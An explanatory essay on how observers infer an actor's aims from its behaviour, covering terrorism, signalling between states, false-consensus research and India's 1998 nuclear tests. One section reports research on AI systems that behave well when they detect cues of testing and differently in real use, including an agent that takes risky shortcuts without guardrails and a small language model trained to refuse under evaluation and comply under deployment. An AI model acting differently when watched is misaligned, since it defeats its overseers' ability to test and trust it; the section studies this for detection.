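Abrahms illustrates this with Russian opinion about Chechnya. During the war of 1994–96, when Chechens mostly fought as guerrillas, about 70% of Russians opposed the war and most were willing to compromise. In September 1999, bombs in apartment buildings killed 229 civilians, and Russians blamed Chechens, though nobody has definitively established who did it. Afterwards only 15% of Russians thought the Chechens were fighting for independence. In a later poll, 71% still liked the idea of trading land for peace but did not trust the Chechens to keep to a deal, most often citing the terrorist acts. This fits the theory well, but fighters from Chechnya had also invaded neighbouring Dagestan that August, which gave Russians a separate reason to doubt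 that the Chechens' aims were limited to Chechnya.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears. No group achieved an ideological aim, whatever it attacked, so the comparison of targets depends on the eight territorial aims. Groups that mainly attacked military targets achieved three out of five, and groups that mainly attacked civilians achieved none out of three. If the three successes had fallen at random among the eight aims, there would be an 18% chance of all three going to groups that mainly attacked military targets. Hezbollah also accounts for two of the three successes. The sample excludes any group that won and disbanded before 2001.

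*Does Terrorism Ever Work?* (Rose and Murphy, 2007) offers a counterexample from outside the list. In March 2004 an improvised network of Islamist militants killed 191 people on trains in Madrid, aiming to get Spanish troops out of Iraq. Three days later voters elected the Socialists, who had promised to withdraw the troops and did. In one poll, 49% of Spaniards thought that withdrawal would make attacks less likely, so about half the public seems to have believed that the bombers had a limited aim. Abrahms replied that the election had been nearly tied before the attack, and that voters mainly punished the government for blaming the Basque group ETA. That is a reasonable answer on whether the bombs changed the policy, but it does much less to explain why so many Spaniards resisted the inference he describes. He accepted that the case might help to show when attacks on civilians could work.

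Other critics dispute what counts as terrorism and what counts as success. Cato Unbound's *Does Terrorism Really Pay Politically?* (2010) contains a reply to a critic who rejected the distinction between attacks on civilians and guerrilla warfare. Without that distinction, Hezbollah's victories count as victories for terrorism. Peter Krause argued in 2013 that the groups may fail because they are small, and that they may also be trying to attract recruits and outdo their rivals. Abrahms (2013) answers that later studies controlled for size, age and foreign support and still found that attacks on civilians made concessions less likely. He agrees that members often have other motives, particularly the rewards of belonging to a close-knit group.

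This concession raises a problem for the 2006 study, which measured success against the groups' stated aims. If many members join for comradeship, a group can fail at every stated aim and still give them what they joined for. But inferring from the failures that the stated aims were false would be just as hasty, because the leaders may sincerely want a state and be wrong about how to get one.

### Testing rival reasons for a decision

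Some scholars doubt that anyone can establish an actor's real reasons, but O'Mahoney thinks these sceptics give up too soon. The sceptics can explain a surprising amount without mentioning reasons. When Afghan warlords changed sides after 2001, for example, most of their followers went with them, and patron-client ties explain this whether the followers acted from loyalty or calculation. But a follower who calculates will leave when the money stops, so an analyst who ignores reasons will sometimes fail to predict what happens next.

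His alternative is to compare possible reasons with three kinds of evidence: what the actor said, what else it did, and what its situation gave it an incentive to do. He prefers the reason that fits the widest range of independent facts, a quality philosophers of science call *consilience*. The political scientist David Broockman took this approach in a study of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. An earlier scholar had read a letter about an alternative bill as a sign that business supported some form of Medicare. Broockman looked at what business groups had said in other circumstances, including before the Democrats' landslide in 1964, and found that they were completely opposed. Much like Frieden's firm, they asked for something other than their first choice, backing the alternative to weaken a law they didn't want.

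O'Mahoney sees no general reason to trust private letters more than public speeches, as historians often do, because people have audiences in private too. An official may hide idealistic motives from colleagues to seem hard-headed. A comparison of President Kennedy's speeches with his recorded private conversations in 1962 found strikingly similar political beliefs in both. O'Mahoney would therefore believe a stated reason unless there is specific evidence against it. Such evidence exists for the emperor Charles V, who said he was making war on two Protestant states because they had broken the peace, but told his sister in a letter that this was a pretext and the real issue was religion. The rule seems too trusting for an actor that knows it is being watched and has much to gain by lying. An observer following it would have believed Germany's peace offers in the 1930s until they found evidence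 against them.

Other actions can also test a stated reason. President Clinton said the United States was sending troops to Haiti in 1994 to restore democracy. The historian Philippe Girard doubted this explanation, partly because Washington had accepted a fraudulent election in the neighbouring Dominican Republic in return for help with the embargo on Haiti. This counts against democracy as an overriding goal, but it doesn't show Clinton was indifferent to it in Haiti. A government can want democracy in two countries and give it up in one to pursue it in the other. O'Mahoney makes a similar point about a person who likes spaghetti but won't eat it on a formal occasion.

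Bayes' rule shows why it matters whether pieces of evidence are independent. If a speech, a troop movement and a budget are each twice as likely under one reason as under another, and are independent given the reason, together they shift the odds by a factor of eight. If one office planned all three to support a cover story, they may shift the odds no more than the speech alone would.

Frieden and O'Mahoney agree more than O'Mahoney's criticism of him suggests. O'Mahoney counts Frieden among the sceptics who hold that preferences are essential to explanation but impossible to observe. Yet Frieden accepts that archives and interviews can help, and that observation is sometimes the best method available. He objects to inferring preferences from behaviour alone, which O'Mahoney's method avoids by also considering the actor's situation.

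### Whose objective is it?

O'Mahoney limits his account to individuals, and a state or a movement may not have an objective in the way a person does. Suppose a cabinet has three equal factions and decides by majority vote how to deal with a hostile neighbour.

| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generals | Attack | Blockade | Talks |
| Diplomats | Blockade | Talks | Attack |
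| Treasury | Talks | Attack | Blockade |

Suppose a cabinet of three equal factions must choose between attack, blockade and talks. The treasury prefers talks, then attack, then blockade, because a long blockade would be expensive. A second faction prefers attack, then blockade, then talks, and a third prefers blockade, then talks, then attack. Each faction has a consistent ranking, but the cabinet as a whole does not, because majorities prefer attack to blockade, blockade to talks, and talks to attack. This is known as Condorcet's paradox, and it lets whoever sets the order of the votes decide the policy. If the cabinet first votes between attack and blockade, and then between the winner and talks, it chooses talks. If it starts with blockade and talks, it chooses attack. A foreign analyst who infers a national objective from the decision is mistaking the chairman's choice of voting order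 for an aim the cabinet shares.

The paradox disappears if the treasury ranks blockade above attack. The three options then lie on a line from mild to severe, and every faction likes an option less the further it is from its favourite. Blockade beats both alternatives, and the cabinet behaves as if it had the diplomats' preferences, because the diplomats are in the middle. In such cases an observer can reasonably treat the state as a single actor.

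An actor's apparent aims can change overnight even if none of its members change their minds. If generals who favour an attack gain a majority in the cabinet, the cabinet will attack. Frieden describes a real puzzle of this kind in Latin America, where countries turned from free trade to protection in the 1930s. The collapse of commodity prices had weakened the exporters who favoured free trade, so power may have passed to other groups. But foreign markets had also become much less attractive, which could have changed the exporters' own views or led governments with the same goals to adopt different policies. An analyst can't tell from the tariffs alone which of these happened. They would need to know what the exporters were asking for and whether they still influenced policy.

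In an armed group, the people who choose the targets may not be the people who make the demands. Abrahms (2015), in *Why Groups Use Terrorism*, reports that drone strikes on leaders made militant groups more likely to attack civilians, as did decentralisation and distance from the leadership. If so, a massacre may reflect the wishes of a local commander whom nobody controls, and a public that takes it as proof of the leaders' aims adds another mistake to the one Jones described. The leaders might gladly accept a border, but a government negotiating with them would also need to find out whether they could make their fighters respect it.

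## Allowing for an actor that knows it is being watched

Unlike a mink pushing at a weighted door, a government that is secretly building a weapon cares what its observers conclude, and it will copy whatever an innocent government would do if it gives up little by doing so. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) argues that there are only two ways rational states can end up fighting when some bargain would have suited both of them better. One is that each state has private knowledge of its own strength and determination and an incentive to misrepresent them.

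### Pooling and separating

Game theorists call actors with different objectives different *types*. Types *pool* when they act alike and *separate* when they act differently. The observer learns nothing about an actor's type from an act on which all types pool, but can identify the type from a single act that only one type would ever perform. Most acts fall between these extremes.

Suppose an observer thinks a state is equally likely to have limited aims or to be expansionist. In this invented example, 90% of states with limited aims would show restraint in a border dispute, but so would 60% of expansionist ones, which prefer to wait for a better moment. Far fewer expansionists would give up a fortress that commands the border.

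| What the state does | If its aims are limited | If it is expansionist | Probability of limited aims afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows restraint | 90% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Shows no restraint | 10% | 40% | 0.20 |
| Gives up the fortress | 70% | 10% | 0.875 |
| Keeps the fortress | 30% | 90% | 0.25 |

Restraint raises the probability of limited aims only from 0.50 to 0.60, because 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60. The concession raises it to 0.875. Refusing the concession is also informative, although nearly a third of harmless states would refuse it too.

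Watching for longer may not help. An expansionist state that has decided to wait ten years will show restraint in all of them, so the later years add very little to the first. Treating each year as independent evidence would wrongly move the odds that the state is not expansionist from even to about 58 to 1 after ten years.

Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* why rising powers are especially hard to read. A weak state has to cooperate with stronger ones whatever it wants, and an expansionist one has a further reason to cooperate, because stronger states could block its rise if they discovered its aims. China's cooperation in the early 2000s was therefore poor evidence of its aims for American observers, since a hostile China might well have behaved the same way. A rising state with compatible aims can also look worse than it is. In the late nineteenth century,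 the United States kept its tariffs high while Britain upheld an open world economy, and the British found it hard to tell whether the Americans opposed that order or were simply leaving Britain with the burden of maintaining it.

An observer can sometimes reduce an actor's incentive to pretend. Yoder mentions two ways a declining power can do this with a rising state. It can withdraw from a region, which leaves the rising state free to do what it likes there, or it can apply limited containment whatever the rising state does, so that the rising state can no longer avoid all containment by behaving well. Both methods have serious drawbacks as ways to learn the rising state's aims.

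### Costly signals

A *costly signal* has to burden an impostor more than an honest actor, and it need not burden the honest actor at all. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. A leader *sinks costs* by doing something whose expense cannot be recovered whatever happens later, such as mobilising troops. A leader *ties hands* by making it painful to back down later, for instance by promising voters that the country will stand firm. In Fearon's models, nobody bluffs with either kind of signal, and leaders do better on average by tying hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledges that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the models does not always hold in real cases.

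Signalling limited aims is harder because a state that shows restraint may expose itself to attack. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes and tests Andrew Kydd's model of this problem as a game. Two states each choose whether to cooperate, without knowing the other's type, and then choose again.

| Type | Both cooperate | Only the other cooperates | Neither cooperates | Only this state cooperates |
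|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited aims | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Expansionist | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The table gives each state's payoffs in the second round. First-round payoffs are the same numbers multiplied by α, which measures how much is at stake in that round. Suppose each state believes there is a one-in-three chance that the other has limited aims. Suppose also that states with limited aims cooperate in the first round and expansionists don't, so that each state then knows the other's type. This pattern will last only if neither type gains by acting differently.

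An expansionist that defects at once expects 2α/3 in the first round and nothing in the second, since nobody trusts it any more. If it cooperates in order to win trust, it expects α(1/3 − 2/3) = −α/3 at first. It can then exploit a trusting partner, which is worth 2/3 on average. Defecting at once is at least as good when

2α/3 ≥ 2/3 − α/3, or α ≥ 2/3.

If a state with limited aims cooperates, it expects α(2/3 − 2/3) = 0 in the first round and 2/3 in the second. If it defects, it expects α/3 in the first round and nothing in the second. It will therefore cooperate as long as α ≤ 2.

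Behaviour therefore distinguishes honest states from expansionist ones when the stakes in the first round are between two-thirds and twice those in the second. If the stakes are lower, expansionists can pretend to be honest without losing too much. If they are higher, honest states find the risk too great. Kydd proved that such a range exists however little the two states trust each other at the start.

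Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play the game for money. At the lowest stakes, players with limited aims made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves, so cooperation was weak evidence of limited aims. At the highest stakes they made nearly 85%. Pairs of these players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the stakes were intermediate, as Kydd's model predicts, but they cooperated much less than it predicts. When initial trust was one in three, 60–80% of these pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. The players were evidently more afraid to send the signal, or less reassured by it, than the model assumes.

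### Aims, resolve and capability

A costly signal does not always reveal an actor's aims. A state that mobilises 100,000 troops over a disputed island shows that it has the troops, and probably that it would fight for the island, but not whether it wants the next island too. Yoder separates the *content* of a state's goals, meaning how far its preferred outcome is from the observer's, from their *intensity*, meaning how much it values each part of what is in dispute, which scholars of bargaining usually call *resolve*. A state that cares passionately about one island and a state that wants the whole archipelago might both mobilise, so the observer learns about the state's resolve but little about which of the two objectives it has.

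An observer can learn about an actor's aims from an act only if the act would set back an actor with different aims more. A state that scraps its landing ships and keeps its coastal guns loses little if it only wants to defend itself, but a great deal if it is planning an invasion. This inference can still fail. The state may have scrapped the ships because it couldn't afford to run them, in which case the observer has learned about its budget rather than its aims. Many weapons can also be used for both attack and defence. And Yoder notes that where defensive weapons are better value, moderately hostile states will buy them too.

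Aggressive acts are also ambiguous. Yoder lists four possible motives for China's push for control in the South China Sea: natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping and national identity. The United States has far more reason to worry about military power and shipping than about the other two. A state with wide ambitions therefore has an incentive to claim a local motive, as Germany did in the 1930s when it said it only wanted to reunite ethnic Germans. Observers could clearly test that claim in March 1939, when Germany occupied Czech lands where few Germans lived.

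### What stated aims are worth

People and machines can misstate their aims without lying, as the language models did when they misdescribed their own medical trade-offs. A strategic actor may also lie, so its words are informative only if lying would indirectly harm it. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) argues that a state that makes a threat, even in private, risks a breach in the whole relationship, so a state that cares little about the dispute has a reason not to make one. Lying can also damage a state's reputation. Trager's *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* cites Anne Sartori's argument that threats are more credible because states need others to believe them in later disputes.

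A state's claim about what it wants can be more credible if it also admits what it would not fight for. Suppose a state claims two provinces and says it would fight for the northern one but not the southern one. It has given up most of its chance of getting the south by bluffing, so it probably does value the north more. In the 1960s the United States let it be known that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more credible. Yoder points out that this works between acknowledged rivals, who want each other to know their priorities. A state that still hopes to pass as friendly has a reason to hide them. The observer therefore needs to know whether the actor fears containment, which would lead it to understate its aims, or wants concessions, which would lead it to overstate them.

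Statements to followers may be better evidence of a leader's aims than statements to rivals, because followers act on them. Recruits join and officers plan on the basis of what a leader says the cause is for, and they may turn on a leader who proves to want something else. Yoder and Haynes list publicly espousing a peaceful ideology as a possible signal of limited aims, when the audience would punish departures from it. Not every audience would, and Yoder reports experiments in which leaders were punished less for breaking an assurance than for failing to carry out a threat, or not punished at all. It also matters whether followers want to hear the statement. A leader who tells militant followers that the movement will settle for half the country is taking a risk, while one who promises them all of it may only be telling them what they want to hear, and probably knows that the rival is listening.

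In Yoder's account, a demand for the whole country can be sincere or an opening bid for a province. Bargainers gain by pretending to want more than they do, but only up to a point, because an opponent who thinks their demands have no limit will see no use in conceding anything and will fight instead. Actors with extreme aims may also announce them, because they want so much that they would rather pursue it now than spend years winning trust. Expansionists who can bear to wait are the most tempted to hide their aims.

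The observer can learn more once the actor stands to lose something by exaggerating its aims. A group that turns down a province and keeps demanding the whole country, even as its allies desert it over the demand, is probably sincere, while one that drops the demand in the first week of serious talks was probably bargaining.

### Can great powers be confident of each other?

Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at Notre Dame, thinks great powers can rarely be confident of each other's intentions, by which he means their plans for threatening or using force. He argued this in an article in the winter of 2014/15 and summarised it in International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015).

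Rosato argues that only a handful of people know a state's plans, and they can lie about them, so outsiders have to infer the plans from something else. He considers the possible indicators and rejects them all. Goals are hard to establish, and even scholars with access to the documents still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or dominance. Goals also don't determine plans, since a state that only wants security may try to get it by destroying its rivals. States that share an ideology have often threatened or fought each other, and on his reading of the evidence democracies are no more peaceful than other states.

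He is equally doubtful about inferring plans from conduct. Great powers rarely disarm enough to prove anything, and at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 they could not tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Joining an international institution proves little if powerful members can ignore its rules. Past actions are a guide only when the same leader is pursuing the same goals in the same circumstances. Even someone who learned a state's plans today could not know what they would be in ten years.

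Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). Glaser and Kydd had long argued that states can show limited aims through restraint that would require an aggressor to give up too much. Kydd's game directly addresses the pessimists' complaint that such signals are always either too small to be believed or too dangerous to send, because it shows that states can look for stakes in between. According to Yoder and Haynes's summary, Glaser is also among the scholars who think that cooperating may be less risky for an uncertain state than assuming the worst, which can start a spiral of hostility with a state that meant no harm. Haas and Owen are known for their work on how ideology affects which states trust each other.

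Rosato answered more fully in his book *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021). In the chapter *Against Optimism*, he rejects six arguments that states can learn each other's intentions, including the argument that several weak clues can add up to a strong one. He also re-examines supposed cases of trust, such as Britain and the United States in 1895–1906 and the two superpowers in 1985–90, and concludes that each side remained acutely uncertain about the other and competed for security.

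The arithmetic supports his critics on that last point, but only if the clues are independent. The speech, troop movement and budget are not, because one office planned them as parts of a single cover story. Even strong combined evidence would not be enough for every observer. A government that is 90% sure of a neighbour's peaceful intentions should still mobilise if it considers a surprise attack ten times as bad as a false alarm.

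Rosato may therefore be right that great powers rarely become confident, and Kydd may be right that signals can change the odds. The historical cases are mainly evidence about confidence. Leaders who stayed uncertain may have lacked good evidence, or they may have discounted the evidence they had, as the students in the laboratory seem to have done. Rosato's point about the future also weakens inferences about objectives less than inferences about plans, because a state can change its plans many times while pursuing the same objective.

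### What leaders and intelligence services looked at

Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, studied which evidence governments have actually used. Her three cases were British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American assessments of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and during Reagan's second term. She read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials.

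She compared three theories. In the first, observers attend to costly actions, such as withdrawing from a foreign war or joining a binding institution. In the second, they watch the adversary's military strength. In her own theory, *selective attention*, leaders rely on vivid information and on whatever they already believe to be revealing, while intelligence services rely on what they know best. To tell the theories apart, she checked when assessments changed and what reasons people gave for them. For example, an arms treaty should change assessments when the adversary signs it if observers attend to costly actions, but only when the weapons are removed if they watch military strength.

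The evidence fitted selective attention best. Leaders drew on their own theories and on impressions from meeting their counterparts, and sometimes ignored costly signals. Intelligence services prioritized the adversary's weapons, which they could count and track over the years.

Soviet conduct during the Carter years could be interpreted in more than one way. In June 1979 the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty, which limited each side to 2,250 missiles and bombers for delivering nuclear weapons. In December it invaded Afghanistan. Both acts required sacrifices, but they suggested opposite intentions. On Yarhi-Milo's theory, officials who already distrust an adversary tend to dismiss a treaty as a trick or a way to save money and treat an invasion as the real evidence, while more trusting colleagues are more likely to take the treaty at face value.

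Her study does not try to settle who was right, since that would require establishing what the German and Soviet leaders intended. A leader's personal impressions may well contain information that a count of missiles does not, but a private meeting also gives a skilled liar a good opportunity to deceive.

### AI systems that can recognise a test

Engineers testing an AI system face a similar difficulty if it behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, published in February, proves that behavioural tests cannot then separate some objectives. The theorem has three assumptions:

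- The testers see the system's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
- The system's behaviour can depend on cues that are correlated with testing.
- At least two objectives lead to the same behaviour in every tested situation and to different behaviour elsewhere.

If every response has the same probability under both objectives at each step of every test, then every possible set of test results also has the same probability under both. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, whatever the results are.

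Most of the conclusion follows from the third assumption. If two objectives agree in every test, the tests cannot distinguish them, whether or not the system recognises that it is being tested. The agent that ran past the coin had looked well trained without detecting any test. Recognition makes further testing less useful, because new tests that carry the same cues only add situations in which the system behaves well. A style of prompt typical of tests is enough of a cue, even if the system never forms the thought that someone is testing it.

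Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that have to cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the tests, but only half the time in ordinary use. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another takes the safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails, and otherwise takes a risky shortcut to save steps. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In ordinary use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. A third kind of agent might want to avoid lava but need the guardrails to find its way. It would also pass the tests and fail later, so the failures alone would not show whether an agent had a different objective or was just lost.

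Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to answer "refuse" when its standing instructions described an evaluation and "comply" when they described deployment. On prompts it had not seen, it gave the trained answer every time. The researcher then reworded the instructions, and over 2,880 trials the model gave the right answer only 15.9% of the time. Two-thirds of its replies were neither word, and it answered "comply" just once. The experiment shows that a model can be trained to behave differently when its instructions describe an evaluation, but not that models learn such a rule without deliberate training. It also suggests that testers can check for such a rule by rewording the cues and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

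The better a system can tell tests from real use, the more its behaviour can differ between them. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on this difference from the amount of information in the cues, and similar reasoning gives a simpler limit. Suppose half of a system's conversations are tests, and it can guess which ones with at most 60% accuracy from what it sees. The probability that it takes any given action can then differ between tests and use by at most 2 × 0.6 − 1, or 20 percentage points. If it can guess with up to 90% accuracy, the limit is 80 points.

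Testers can lower the limit by making their tests more like real conversations, but the limit would have to be very low to rule out rare behaviour. A system that could tell tests from real conversations with only 50.5% accuracy could still do something in 1% of real conversations that it never did in a test.

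## Recognising and correcting the projection of one's own motives

An observer can misread an actor's objectives even when the actor hides nothing. An analyst may assume that a foreign cabinet has the same goals as the analyst's own government, holds the same beliefs, or wants to avoid the same losses. Any of these assumptions can lead the analyst to infer the wrong objective from accurate reports.

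### Ends, beliefs and costs

Analysts who project their own ends leave unfamiliar ones off the list, as with religious duty in the case of the expelled inspectors.

Analysts who project their own beliefs onto an actor can list every possible objective and still misjudge how likely each one is to produce the observed behaviour. The analyst who overestimated the government's fear of an air strike, and so concluded that the government was fanatical, made this mistake.

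Analysts also misjudge the likelihoods when they assume that an actor weighs losses against gains as they would. In the earlier figures, a government that wanted to show defiance at home had a 20% chance of expelling the inspectors. Suppose the analyst comes from a trading nation where no cabinet would risk sanctions for approval at home, and so puts that chance at 5%. After the expulsion, the probability that the motive was defiance then falls from 15% to 4%, and the probability of a weapon rises from 50% to 56%.

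Waiting for more evidence can make this kind of error worse. If the government commits three independent acts of defiance and the analyst underestimates how strongly each one points to defiance by a factor of four, the analyst's odds of defiance against the other motives end up 64 times too low.

### Students and sandwich boards

In *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students could refuse and still get their course credit, and 60% agreed. When asked how many other students would agree, those who had agreed guessed 62% on average, and those who had refused guessed 33%.

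The same pattern appeared in questionnaires. On 32 of 34 either-or items, students who put themselves in a category thought it more common than other students did. Those who preferred brown bread to white guessed that 52.5% of students shared their taste, while those who preferred white guessed that 37.4% preferred brown. The effect was negligible for everyday activities such as playing tennis.

Ross and colleagues asked students to wear a sandwich board and to guess how many others would agree to do so. They concluded that people see a false consensus around their own choices. But 60% of the students agreed, and those students guessed the share almost perfectly. The students who refused were far off, though even they may have had a good reason for their guess.

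### When one's own choice is evidence

In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that people are right to treat their own choices as evidence about others. Dawes (1999) explains that the inference rests on a correlation, which works in both directions. If a choice is common, any one person is more likely to make it, so finding that one person makes it, even if that person is oneself, is a reason to think it is common.

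Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, set out the arithmetic with an urn of red and blue chips in which every mixture is equally likely. Before drawing a chip, we should expect half to be blue. Drawing a blue chip makes each mixture more or less probable in proportion to its share of blue, and the expected share rises to two-thirds. After *k* blue chips in *n* draws from a large urn, the expected share is

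(k + 1) / (n + 2).

A student who knows nothing else about how people react to sandwich boards has in effect drawn one chip. A student who agreed should guess that 67% of others would agree, and one who refused should guess 33%. The students' actual guesses averaged 62% and 33%, so these guesses alone don't show that anybody reasoned badly.

Students do know other things about their peers, and the more they know, the less their own choice should count. Krueger and Clement asked students to imagine learning that 20 participants had all agreed to wear the board. By the formula, a student who would also agree should then guess 22/23, or 96%, and one who would refuse should guess 21/23, or 91%. The gap should shrink from 33 points to about 4. But the students raised their guesses too little, and their own choices still biased them. In another experiment, a student's own answer to a personality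 question made a difference of 21 points to the student's guess about the population, while a stranger's answer made a difference of less than 10. Each answer was a sample of one, so the two should have counted about equally. Dawes was right that people should use their own choices as evidence, but people give those choices too much weight.

The argument also depends on whether the actor and the observer come from the same population. Vanberg, in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, shows that one's own choice is informative about other people's when everyone's traits are drawn from the same unknown distribution. That assumption is reasonable for predicting whether other people will like a new food, but much less safe for an official who would give way to sanctions and wants to know whether a foreign government would.

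If the official and the government come from the same population, and there is no other evidence, the formula gives a 67% chance that the government will give way. If they have nothing relevant in common, the official's reaction is not evidence about the government, and the estimate is 50%. An official who thinks the first case has a 30% chance of being true, and the second 70%, should estimate 0.3 × 67% + 0.7 × 50%, or about 55%.

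Suppose the government has faced six such threats and given way once. From that record, the estimated chance that it gives way next time is (1 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 25%. Counting the official's own reaction as a seventh case would raise the estimate to 33%, which is a mistake if the official belongs to a different population. Someone who only asks "what would I do?" makes a much bigger mistake, because they give one imagined case more weight than six real ones.

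People seem partly aware that they are a poor guide to those unlike them. Krueger and Clement report earlier work in which people relied too much on their own answers when judging the general population or their own sex, but not when judging the other sex. But an observer who stops using themselves as a guide needs another basis for guessing, and may pick a worse one.

### Giving other people worse motives

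In an American survey of would-be lawyers, 64% said that they were drawn by an interest in the law, but 62% thought that their peers were motivated by money. Heath (1999) cites this survey in *On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships* and reports a test of the same tendency in 74 business students in Chicago. Each student ranked eight motives for working, then predicted how classmates, Citibank managers and Citibank customer service staff had ranked them. Four of the motives were external: pay, benefits, job security and a manager's praise. The other four were internal, such as learning new things.

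Only 22% of the students ranked an external motive first for themselves, but 85% predicted that the service staff would. On average, they expected the staff to rank pay first. The staff ranked it seventh and put developing their skills first. The students' predictions had a correlation of −0.30 with the staff's real ranking, which is worse than random guessing. The students' rankings of their own motives would have been better predictions, with a correlation of 0.22.

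Heath offered the students $10 for accurate predictions, and 12% of them earned it. If they had all assumed that everyone else had exactly their own motives, 62% would have earned it. Telling them never to assume that others are like themselves would have been bad advice here.

The staff's ranking was only a stated preference. Nobody watched them choose between higher pay and more training, and people may play down their interest in money. But the students' own rankings were stated preferences too, so this doesn't explain why the students expected such a large difference. In a later study, Heath found that students overrated external motives less when the other person's job appealed to them. They may have found it easier to believe that someone enjoyed work they could imagine enjoying themselves.

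Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, found a similar gap between enemies. They asked Americans how much each political party's part in conflict was motivated by love of its own side and how much by hatred of the other. They asked representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians similar questions about support for violence. The table gives the average ratings.

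| Who answered | Own side: love | Own side: hate | Other side: love | Other side: hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 Democrats and Republicans | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| 497 Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| 1,266 Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

All three groups rated love above hate for their own side and hate above love for their opponents, although Palestinians rated their own love and hate almost equally. Israelis and Palestinians therefore disagree about what drives each side. The ratings can't show who is right, so Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency in people's answers rather than an error.

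Strictly speaking, this is the reverse of projection. People recognise love of their own group as a reason for fighting but don't consider that it might also move their enemies. In a further sample of 498 Israelis, the more people favoured hatred as the explanation of Palestinian violence, the less willing they tended to be to negotiate, though the correlation was only −0.23. Causation could also run the other way, if people who have given up on negotiation come to think worse of the other side.

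### India's nuclear tests of 1998

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and did not test another for 24 years. In early 1998 the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, campaigned on a manifesto that promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", according to *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998). It took office in March, leading a minority coalition with Atal Behari Vajpayee as prime minister. When American officials warned against testing, Indian leaders replied that they were reviewing their security policy and were unlikely to do anything hasty.

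India set off three underground nuclear explosions on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May, Vajpayee told parliament in *Recent Nuclear Tests in Pokhran* (1998). American intelligence had given no warning. The CIA's director, Tenet, said "We did not get it right. Period" in *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet* (1998).

*Learning to Think the Unthinkable* (Fair, 2005) draws on interviews with American officials and analysts in early 1999 to explain why a published promise counted for so little. They had been largely confident that sanctions and treaties made testing not worth it for India, and that India had too much to lose by damaging its improving relations with Washington. In Delhi, the same treaties seemed to be closing off the chance to test. Many Indian scientists thought that the 1974 test had not given them a reliable weapon and that they would have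 to test again at some point. A treaty banning all tests was due for review in September 1999, and India's growing trade would make sanctions hurt more every year. Everyone Fair interviewed had played down India's alarm about this.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much this difference in belief could matter. Suppose India values a proven weapon at 10 and the harm from sanctions at 6, so testing now is worth 4. Waiting is worth 5 if India can still test later and nothing if it can't. India should then test now if it thinks the chance of keeping the option is below 80%. An American who puts that chance at 95% will expect India to wait, but an Indian cabinet that puts it at 50% will test, even if both agree on the value of the bomb and the harm from sanctions.

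The American forecast also had a basis other than projection. Indian governments had seriously considered testing, or come under pressure to, in 1982–83, 1995, 1996 and 1997, and had held back each time. Under the urn formula, the chance of a test on the fifth occasion would be only one in six. But that calculation treats several governments as one actor. The BJP had held office only once before, for 12 days in 1996, and Vajpayee had authorised tests almost immediately. He withdrew the order because he might lose a confidence vote and leave his successors to face the consequences. American satellites detected activity at the site that spring, but did not reveal that scientists had already lowered at least one device into a shaft.

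India also worked hard to hide its preparations. In 1995 American satellites had spotted activity at the Pokhran desert test site. The American ambassador showed Indian officials the pictures, and the government called off the test. Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, describes how India used what it had learned from the pictures. Crews worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual place by dawn. They covered the shafts with camouflage netting and the cables with sand and plants. Scientists travelled under false names and wore army fatigues at the site. Even senior cabinet ministers didn't know of the decision to test. At Chandipur, a missile range more than a thousand miles away, the Indians made preparations for a small anti-aircraft missile test look like those for a long-range one, and American satellites reportedly concentrated on that range.

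Tenet asked a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, to review the failure within ten days. At a press conference on 2 June, Jeremiah said that both intelligence officers and policymakers had assumed the BJP would behave as Americans behave. The review also found that the agencies collected far more satellite imagery than they could examine. It recommended better coordination, more use of outside experts, and people whose job would be to argue for contrary hypotheses.

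Concealment explains well why nobody predicted the date, but it can't explain why so few people expected a test at all, since the BJP had announced its intention in public. Fair argues on similar grounds that the explosions should have been a tactical surprise at most. Projection probably also made the concealment more effective. Best reports that American agencies watched Pokhran regularly but not constantly, and an analyst who expected a test would have had a strong reason to ask for more surveillance.

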